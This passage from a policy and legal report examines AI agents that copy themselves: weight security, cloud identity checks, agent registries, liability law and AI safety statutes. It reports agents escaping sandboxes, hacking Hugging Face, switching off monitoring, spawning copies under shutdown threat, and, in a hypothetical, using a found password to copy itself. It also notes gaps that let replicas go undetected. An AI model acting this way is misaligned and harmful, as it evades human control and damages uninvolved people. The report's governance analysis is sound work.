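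RAND wrote mainly about human thieves, but an agent with access to internal systems is in much the same position as a dishonest employee. Limiting outgoing data is particularly useful against both. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day could leave the servers that hold the weights, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, which would give the developer's staff plenty of time to notice.

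No agent is known to have stolen model weights, so it is hard to say how much difference stronger security would have made. The incident that came closest may have been on 19 July, when agents took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. In the Mythos Preview sandbox escape, the weights were on a separate, better-protected system, as RAND recommends.

The developer does most of the checks on its own weight security. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it has reached its target security level unless it invites them to check. Weight security also has no effect on openly published models, or on copies of a scaffold that keep using a hosted model.

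### Identity checks on cloud customers

A replica needs an account to rent a server. If cloud providers verified their customers' identities, as banks do, investigators could start from the account holder's name. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes this for users of large amounts of computing power. Providers would record each user's identity, planned AI projects and usage, and refuse large-scale access to anyone they had not verified. Regulators would inspect the records.

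In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau said the rule would also apply to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Fortune (2024) reported that providers would have to reveal foreign customers' names and IP addresses and report suspicious activity.

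The proposed rule requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted, and no final version appears to have been issued. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that a 2023 executive order imposed these identity checks, but the order left the Commerce Department to write the rule. The national emergency on which the proposal rests remains in force because the president extended it to April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

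A newer US rule instead places controls on data centres that let restricted foreign customers use advanced chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and they took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is needed for chips destined for a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

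The threshold is 12 million on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. The Qwen model that copied itself most successfully in Palisade's tests needed a single data-centre processor. The new rule may make data centres ask more questions about who their customers are, but it was not designed to catch a replica on one rented server and is very unlikely to do so.

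Identity checks on every customer, including small ones, would be more relevant. An identity check stopped every model in AISI's April 2025 tests, though a human accomplice could complete one on an agent's behalf. The Hugging Face attackers worked through a rented computer. A verified customer record for it might have shortened the search for whoever was behind them, but if the agents had taken over somebody's account, the record might have pointed to an innocent person.

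These checks miss any replica on a purchased machine. They also miss replicas on hacked servers, where the customer record is accurate but names the victim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer turned away by one provider can try another or split the work among several.

### Registration of replicas

*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further than the other proposals because it would require an agent to get permission before copying itself. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each agent has an entry in a registry that names the legal person responsible for it. The operator writes a replication policy in advance that states whether the agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times, and on which models and computers the copies may run.

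If an automatic check finds that the policy allows a copy, the registry records the copy as a "child entry" under the original. The copy receives a credential with no more authority than its creator's. Cancelling the original's authority also cancels its copies' authority. Banks, airlines and other businesses in the scheme would refuse to deal with an agent that can't show a valid registration.

A registry that limits the number of copies would work well for an agent that makes too many copies of itself while doing its job. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment, several models responded to the threat to their service by running more than three copies. A registry with a limit of three would have blocked the fourth, as long as the agents couldn't start copies without going through the check.

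Registration would have done little against the replicas in Palisade's experiment, which spread across four countries without buying anything or asking anyone for service. The paper proposing the scheme claims only that an unregistered replica would find it harder to get computing power, payments or data from participating businesses.

The added difficulty depends on how many businesses take part. The paper argues that the benefit grows with the share of agents registered, and that governments should therefore require registration before agents are widely used. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and the simulations the paper describes are still to come.

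### An office agent starts a helper

Suppose the bookkeeper from earlier sections asks an agent, A, to prepare the monthly accounts, and A starts a second agent, B, to sort the invoices. The firm uses identifiers, delegated credentials and a protected log.

| Time | Event | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The bookkeeper authorises A | Her identity, A's identifier, permission to read invoices and draft payments of up to $500, expiry at 17:00, and her signature |
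| 9:10 | A starts B | B's identifier, A's identifier as its parent, permission to read invoices only, expiry at 10:00, A's signature, and a link to the 9:00 entry |
| 9:15 | B opens an invoice | B's identifier, the invoice, and confirmation that both signatures are valid |
| 9:20 | B tries to draft a $400 payment | The request and the refusal, since A did not pass on that permission |
| 9:30 | B copies itself to a stranger's computer | The size and destination of the transfer, if the firm records outgoing traffic |
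| 10:00 | B's credential expires | The expiry, and a refusal of any later request that uses it |

Until 9:30, anyone with access to the record can trace each of B's actions through A to the bookkeeper. If B misbehaves, the firm can cancel B's credential alone, or cancel A's, which stops both agents from using the firm's systems.

For the next half hour, the copy can use B's credential, and the firm's log will record everything the copy does as B's activity. The firm can prevent this by tying the credential to a key stored in its own hardware, because the copy can't take that key with it.

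After 10:00 the firm's systems refuse the copy, but it keeps running. The firm can't switch it off because it is on someone else's machine, and the machine's owner doesn't know it is there. If the copy finds and uses the owner's passwords, other services will record the owner as the person responsible.

The chain of responsibility breaks at 9:30 because nobody with authority approved the copy. A registry would not have approved it either, but B can send files without one. If the firm recorded the transfer, an investigator who found the copy could trace it to B and then to the bookkeeper. If the copy had since moved to a second stranger's computer, the investigator would also need the first stranger's records, and few people keep any. Even a complete trail would show only that the bookkeeper had authorised an agent to read invoices and draft small payments. Whether her firm is liable for the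 copy is a separate legal question.

### Privacy

An identifier that helps investigators follow an agent across services also helps others do so. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to the cookies that track people across websites, and warns that a long-running agent's history could reveal a lot about its user. Governments might force companies to hand over the names behind the IDs, and less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

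Proponents reply that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name so that the service doesn't need to know it. The intermediary would release the name only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "name-blind" registry, and South and colleagues propose giving an agent separate credentials for work and private life.

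If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, services can combine their records to learn about its user's habits without learning the user's name. A different identifier for each service would prevent that, but then only the intermediary could connect an agent's actions across services, which would slow investigations. Identifying agents only for risky actions seems a reasonable compromise. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with large financial transactions and contact with people.

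ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing cloud customers' information would create new privacy risks and that the proposed checks would be ineffective. Providers can avoid some of the intrusion by counting the hours of chip time each customer uses, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a small replica would not use enough chip time to stand out.

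### Cost

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry through which anyone could trace an agent's ownership, and estimates that each credential check would add a delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds. An office agent that needed 1,000 checks a day would wait between about two and five minutes in total, which most firms would hardly notice. The delay would be a bigger problem for agents that trade or negotiate at high speed.

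Keeping the information current could take more work than the checks themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that firms should know who operates an agent, which model it uses, what it may spend and how to revoke its authority. It adds that they must keep monitoring these details because agents may change their tools or model. Irregular reported an agent that changed its own underlying model, and a single check at the start would not catch such a change.

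ITIF also complained that identity checks would make American cloud providers less competitive. This is a fair point about rules that apply in only one country, because a customer who dislikes the checks can rent a server elsewhere.

### Who controls the registry

If businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents, whoever runs the registry can shut an agent's owner out of a large part of the economy. People who run their own agents might have to switch to a big company's service just to get an accepted ID. *Law at the Speed of AI* would make the registry independent of AI companies and answerable to a court or regulator, and would let governments accredit outside organisations to run it. Its protocols would be open, although Nooriam, the company that develops them, currently controls them.

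An independent certifier may still do its job badly. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A weak registry for agents could similarly make bad operators look trustworthy.

Proponents disagree about how strict ID requirements should be. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments in which agents without IDs can still use services, perhaps under tighter restrictions. That reduces the power of whoever issues the IDs, but unregistered replicas could also use those services. The stricter scheme would exclude more replicas, but also more people who have done nothing wrong. Strict checks are easier to justify for renting powerful processors or moving large sums than for reading a website.

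### Openly published models

None of these measures prevents someone who runs an open model on a private computer from removing any identifying software that comes with it. The usual reply is that the model's operator will still want servers, payments and accounts from other people, and that services can demand identification at that point.

This is a good reply for a replica that has to pay for its own computing power. It would need a cloud account and customers, and both the cloud provider and the customers could ask who was responsible for it. The reply is much weaker for a replica that runs on stolen computing power. Copies on hacked television boxes would need no cloud account and could spread without dealing with any business that checks registrations. Once someone had found the copies, knowing their operator's name would mainly help decide who should answer for the damage, because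 switching off the operator's own computer would not stop them.

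## Who is liable under existing law for what an agent does without permission?

Under existing law, only a person or an organisation can be held liable for what an AI agent does. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't own money or sign a contract in its own name, and no court can fine or imprison it. The operator usually faces the greatest legal risk, mainly from civil claims that it was careless. Criminal charges are much less likely unless somebody wanted the agent to break in.

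Much of the law on this question is untested. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

Suppose the agent at the bookkeeper's firm can't open a file it needs for the monthly accounts. It comes across an IT contractor's password, logs in to his cloud hosting account, and starts a copy of itself on a server there to carry on the work. Nobody told it to do any of this. After three weeks the contractor notices a $40,000 bill, and by then the copy has read files belonging to his other clients.

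### Computer crime

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). Some victims can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they open files or folders that are off limits, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to see.

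The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires a particular state of mind. A person commits an offence under section 1 only if they make a computer do something intending to get access to a program or data, and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. They don't need to have a particular computer in mind.

The US and British laws also contain offences of recklessness, but these do not necessarily cover an operator who knows that its agents misbehave and runs them anyway, because the recklessness applies only to the damage. A US prosecutor still has to prove that the defendant intentionally gained access without authorisation, and a British prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised.

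Nobody in the example meets these conditions. The agent logged in, but it isn't a person. The bookkeeper only wanted her accounts finished, and the developer had never heard of the contractor. If the bookkeeper had told the agent to use any password it could find, a jury could infer that she intended the login.

The Hugging Face case has a similar gap. OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to hack, but only into test targets. KQED reported that the models "were not told to leave the building". US courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only if a person believes that something is very likely true and deliberately avoids finding out, so misreading an alert does not qualify.

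### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Prosecutors and victims also have to establish who "accessed" the computer. In a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's traffic. The assistant entered the store with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that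 would have kept the assistant out.

According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August, the court overturned the injunction. It held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so somebody else must have accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed the site. It reached the same result under California's computer crime law, which also covers a person "causing the access".

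The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute had made a related argument in the case, noting that journalists and researchers use automated tools that enter accounts with users' permission.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners must be able to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If that statement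 was about how Comet connects to Amazon, the allegation could undermine the ruling, which depends on that point.

The ruling is narrow. An extract published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) stresses that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", and the court declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, and no customer had sent them, so a court could not attribute their access to a user.

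In the bookkeeper's case, the firm's own server contacted the contractor's account, so a court following this reasoning would probably find that the firm or the bookkeeper had accessed it. The contractor would still have to show that they did so intentionally, which treating the agent as a tool doesn't establish.

Contract law is a useful alternative for a business like Amazon, whose customers have agreed to its terms. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September, its message to users cited those terms. Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's analysis, warns that this approach could expose ordinary users to legal claims if they don't check the terms of every site their agent visits. Contract law also doesn't help when the parties have no agreement, as with the bookkeeper's firm and the contractor's cloud host.

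### Agency law

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. If this rule applied to AI agents, the contractor would have to show that the agent was doing its job when it harmed him, but not that the firm itself was careless.

The word "agent" is misleading here. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, an agent must be a person, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

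A court could still compare the agent to an employee, since employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. An employee who borrows a colleague's password to finish the accounts is probably acting in the course of her work, while one who mines cryptocurrency for himself on the office computers probably isn't. Agents in most of the published incidents were pursuing an assigned task, so the analogy would usually make the operator liable. It would work badly for an agent like ROME, whose mining served none of its tasks, because the operator's defence would get stronger the further the agent strayed from its work.

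Contract law is clearer. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can make a binding contract for its user even if no human reviewed the contract. If the agent had rented a server in the firm's name, the firm would probably have to pay the bill.

### Negligence

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a kind that a sensible person would have foreseen. The claimant does not have to show that anyone intended the harm. California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property (quoted in California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

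US lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is lower than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose keeping passwords where the agent can't find them would cost the firm $2,000 a year, and failing to do so would leave a 1% annual chance of a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, so the firm should pay for the precaution. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected loss would be $500, and the firm could reasonably do without it. The result depends heavily on the probability of a loss, and developers haven't published the figures a court would need to estimate that probability for ordinary office work.

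Harm from agents also becomes more foreseeable as incidents become public. In 2024, a small firm could plausibly have argued that nobody expected a bookkeeping agent to log in with someone else's password. That argument is harder to make now that Anthropic has reported early versions of Mythos Preview doing much the same during its employees' ordinary work. Developers usually see such behaviour in their own tests before their customers encounter it, so they have reason to warn customers early.

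A claimant with a strong case that the defendant was careless can still lose, because courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses such as the contractor's $40,000 bill. He would have a stronger claim if his contract with the firm required it to protect his account, since he could then sue for breach of contract.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts. A company might make a similar argument to avoid paying for what its agent did on its own.

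California has since ruled this defence out by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the claimant's harm. The bill, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

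Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read an early draft of the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system. In September 2025, the state senate amended the bill to clarify which defences remained, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or organisation was partly at fault.

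The practical effect is therefore small. According to the committee's analysis, no defendant was known to have won with the forbidden argument, and one of the bill's supporters said it would not make cases easier to prove. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition may matter most when a jury divides the blame. Since the agent is neither a person nor an organisation, a defendant can't ask the jury to assign it, say, 60% of the fault and leave the victim without that share of the damages.

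Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. The firm in the example could argue that it had no reason to expect the agent to use that password, but not that it isn't responsible because the agent made the decision.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the first major government lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Fifteen other states had already demanded more openness from the company on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later.

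California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, on two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which means interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

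Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about safety. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

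The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million violations would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

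OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with Bonta's office. The case is at a very early stage, since a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks stronger than the nuisance claim. To prove deception, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its records, without working out why the agents acted as they did. To prove nuisance, it has to connect an attack on one company to a right the public shares. Hugging Face says agents accessed five customer datasets, a fairly small number, so Bonta relies partly on the risk to critical infrastructure. There is some support for nuisance claims this broad. In 2017, a California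 appeals court upheld one against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous.

Winning might not compensate the victim. Restitution returns money that a defendant took, but Hugging Face's costs came from investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems. It would probably have to bring its own claim to recover those costs.

### Product liability

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness if a defect in the product caused the harm. US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT may help settle this, because it includes claims for both strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns alleged harm from chatbot conversations, not agents' access to computers.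 The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, and the 1985 directive will continue to apply to products already on sale.

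Under the new directive, a court assessing whether a product is defective can consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise later from its updates or its failure to provide security updates. To make defects easier to prove, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove.

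Even so, the directive would do almost nothing for the contractor. Only individuals can claim, and only for personal injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Property and data used purely for work don't qualify. He couldn't recover the $40,000 bill, but he might have a claim against the manufacturer if the copy had deleted his family photographs. The cloud host couldn't claim because it is a company.

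Most break-ins by agents cause kinds of loss that the directive does not cover. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses harmed by agents in Europe therefore have to rely mainly on each country's ordinary law of negligence and contract.

### Who would pay in the example?

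The cloud host would probably bill the contractor first. Cloud companies' terms commonly make account holders responsible for whatever happens under their passwords, so the host could ask him for the $40,000 even though he did nothing. He would then try to recover the money from the firm.

Suppose the rule on financial losses does not bar the contractor's claim, and a California jury finds the firm 70% at fault for giving the agent too much access, the contractor 20% for leaving his password where others could find it, and the developer 10% for failing to warn its customers. The contractor would recover $32,000, which is his loss minus his own 20% share. California allows him to collect all of that from the firm, which could then ask the developer for its $4,000 share.

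| Party | If the agent uses a model hosted by its developer | If the firm installed an openly published model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm (operator) | Most likely to pay, through negligence or its contract with the contractor | Even more exposed, since it chose, installed and perhaps modified the model |
| Developer | May share the blame if it knew of the behaviour and gave no warning, or kept serving the copy after learning about it | Harder to reach, because it had no customer relationship and no way to stop the copy |
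| Contractor | Owes the host first and may bear part of the loss for poor password security | The same |
| Cloud host | Unlikely to be liable until somebody tells it about the copy | The same, but its response matters more because it may be the only party able to stop the copy quickly |

If the copy relies on a hosted model, the developer can cut it off after learning about it. A developer that knows about the copy and does nothing for a month will struggle to argue that it bears no responsibility for that month's losses.

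The developer of an openly published model can't do that, but the contractor could still argue that the developer was careless to publish it without better safeguards. AB 316 would apply to the developer as well, but the contractor would have to show that the decision to publish led to harm done much later on someone else's computer. Open licences usually disclaim liability. That may protect the developer from the firm, which accepted the licence, but not necessarily from the contractor, who never agreed to it.

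The EU directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It is not yet clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. A business that builds a free model into a product it sells can be liable for defects in the model, so an EU consumer would often have someone to claim against.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability for illegal material they store for customers, as long as they don't know about it and act quickly once they do. Someone who wants a copy removed should therefore notify the host in writing, even if the host is not to blame for the copy being there.

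All of these claims depend on an investigator being able to connect the copy to the firm, and if nobody can, the contractor bears the cost.

### Strict liability

Negligence law leaves the victim with the loss if the operator took reasonable care. Strict liability would make the operator or developer pay anyway. US courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) argues for extending it to training and deploying advanced AI systems.

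Weil worries that some disasters would cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter companies enough. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose an agent caused $1 million of damage, and the same conduct carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, so the company would pay up to that amount on top of the $1 million.

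The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-10,000 probability. Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred, which would turn a $100 million award into $1 million or $10 billion. Critics of strict liability also worry that it would discourage useful products and fall hardest on small developers and those who publish their models.

The case for strict liability is strongest for hacking tests run with the usual safeguards off. Few organisations run them, they are unusually dangerous, and strangers who get hurt gain nothing from them directly. Using an office agent to prepare accounts is much harder to compare with blasting. Making the agent's operator pay for every loss might still be sensible, but that would need a reason other than unusual danger.

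### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability doesn't help a victim if the defendant has no money. Governments could require operators or developers to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. A similar arrangement for agents would let the contractor be paid before the firm and the developer had settled their dispute.

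Insurers would also have a reason to demand better precautions. For instance, they might charge less to a firm that keeps credentials away from its agents.

The cover would be difficult to price because many firms use the same few models, so one fault could cause losses at many of them at once. If 10,000 firms each face a 0.1% annual chance of a $2 million loss, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $20 million, and could cover them with an average premium of a little over $2,000. But if an update made agents at 1,000 of those firms cause that loss in the same week, the claims would come to $2 billion. Insurers would probably cap their cover or refuse to sell it unless governments agreed to bear the largest losses.

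### A duty on agents to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse seriously illegal actions even when users order them, and that the law could place duties directly on agents without giving them rights. Such duties would address the problem of intent in the criminal statutes, because a court could ask whether the agent broke its duty without finding a person who intended the break-in.

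A court would still need some way to decide what an agent "intended". *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) suggests avoiding the question by using objective standards, which compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Logging in with a contractor's password would fail that comparison regardless of what was happening inside the model.

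One objection is that laws are often vague and differ between countries. Even judges disagreed about whether Perplexity's assistant was breaking the law on Amazon's site, and an agent that refused to do anything that might be illegal somewhere would be of little use. Another objection is that designing an agent to obey rules doesn't guarantee that it will. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear rules and worked hard to get around them.

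A court also cannot punish an agent that breaks its duty. The penalty would have to fall on the operator or developer, so the proposal is a new way of deciding when they are liable. It could still help the contractor, who would only have to prove that the agent did something that would be unlawful for a person to do. The firm would then have to pay, even if he did not show which precaution it had missed.

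## What do AI safety laws and company policies already require?

As of December 2026, the few AI safety laws in force place most of their duties on the companies that train the largest models. The European Union's rules come closest to covering self-replication. They would probably require a developer to report that its agent had broken into another company during an internal test. California's law probably would not, and similar laws in New York and Illinois don't take effect until 1 January 2027. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but each later dropped or downgraded it.

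### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". According to METR's (2026) comparison of AI safety laws, a model normally falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although the European AI Office can add or exempt models. Recital 110 of the Act lists "risks from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among the dangers. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

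The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, contains most of the practical detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way.

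Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must assess. The code defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication as a possible source. Signatories must also protect their model weights against insiders, which under the code include models that try to exfiltrate themselves.

Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day limit covers exfiltration of weights by a thief or by the model itself. It runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The report must include the chain of events and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*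 (2025). Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

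Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, a Euronews headline presented the incidents as the first test of these powers (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission may struggle to use them often, since its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

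### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

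- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An agent that copied itself to avoid shutdown would fit the last description, but only if the likely damage were that large.

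Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

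Under California's SB 53, a developer whose model copied its own weights to a stranger's server would not automatically have to report it to the state. If nobody was hurt, the duty to report would depend on whether the model had used deception and whether the event demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code would require a report of the same event within five days. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes weight theft causing property damage, so the legislature had broader wording available.

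The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

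Even without an incident, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish and comply with a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking them. It is too early to say how well this works. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

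### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's and uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

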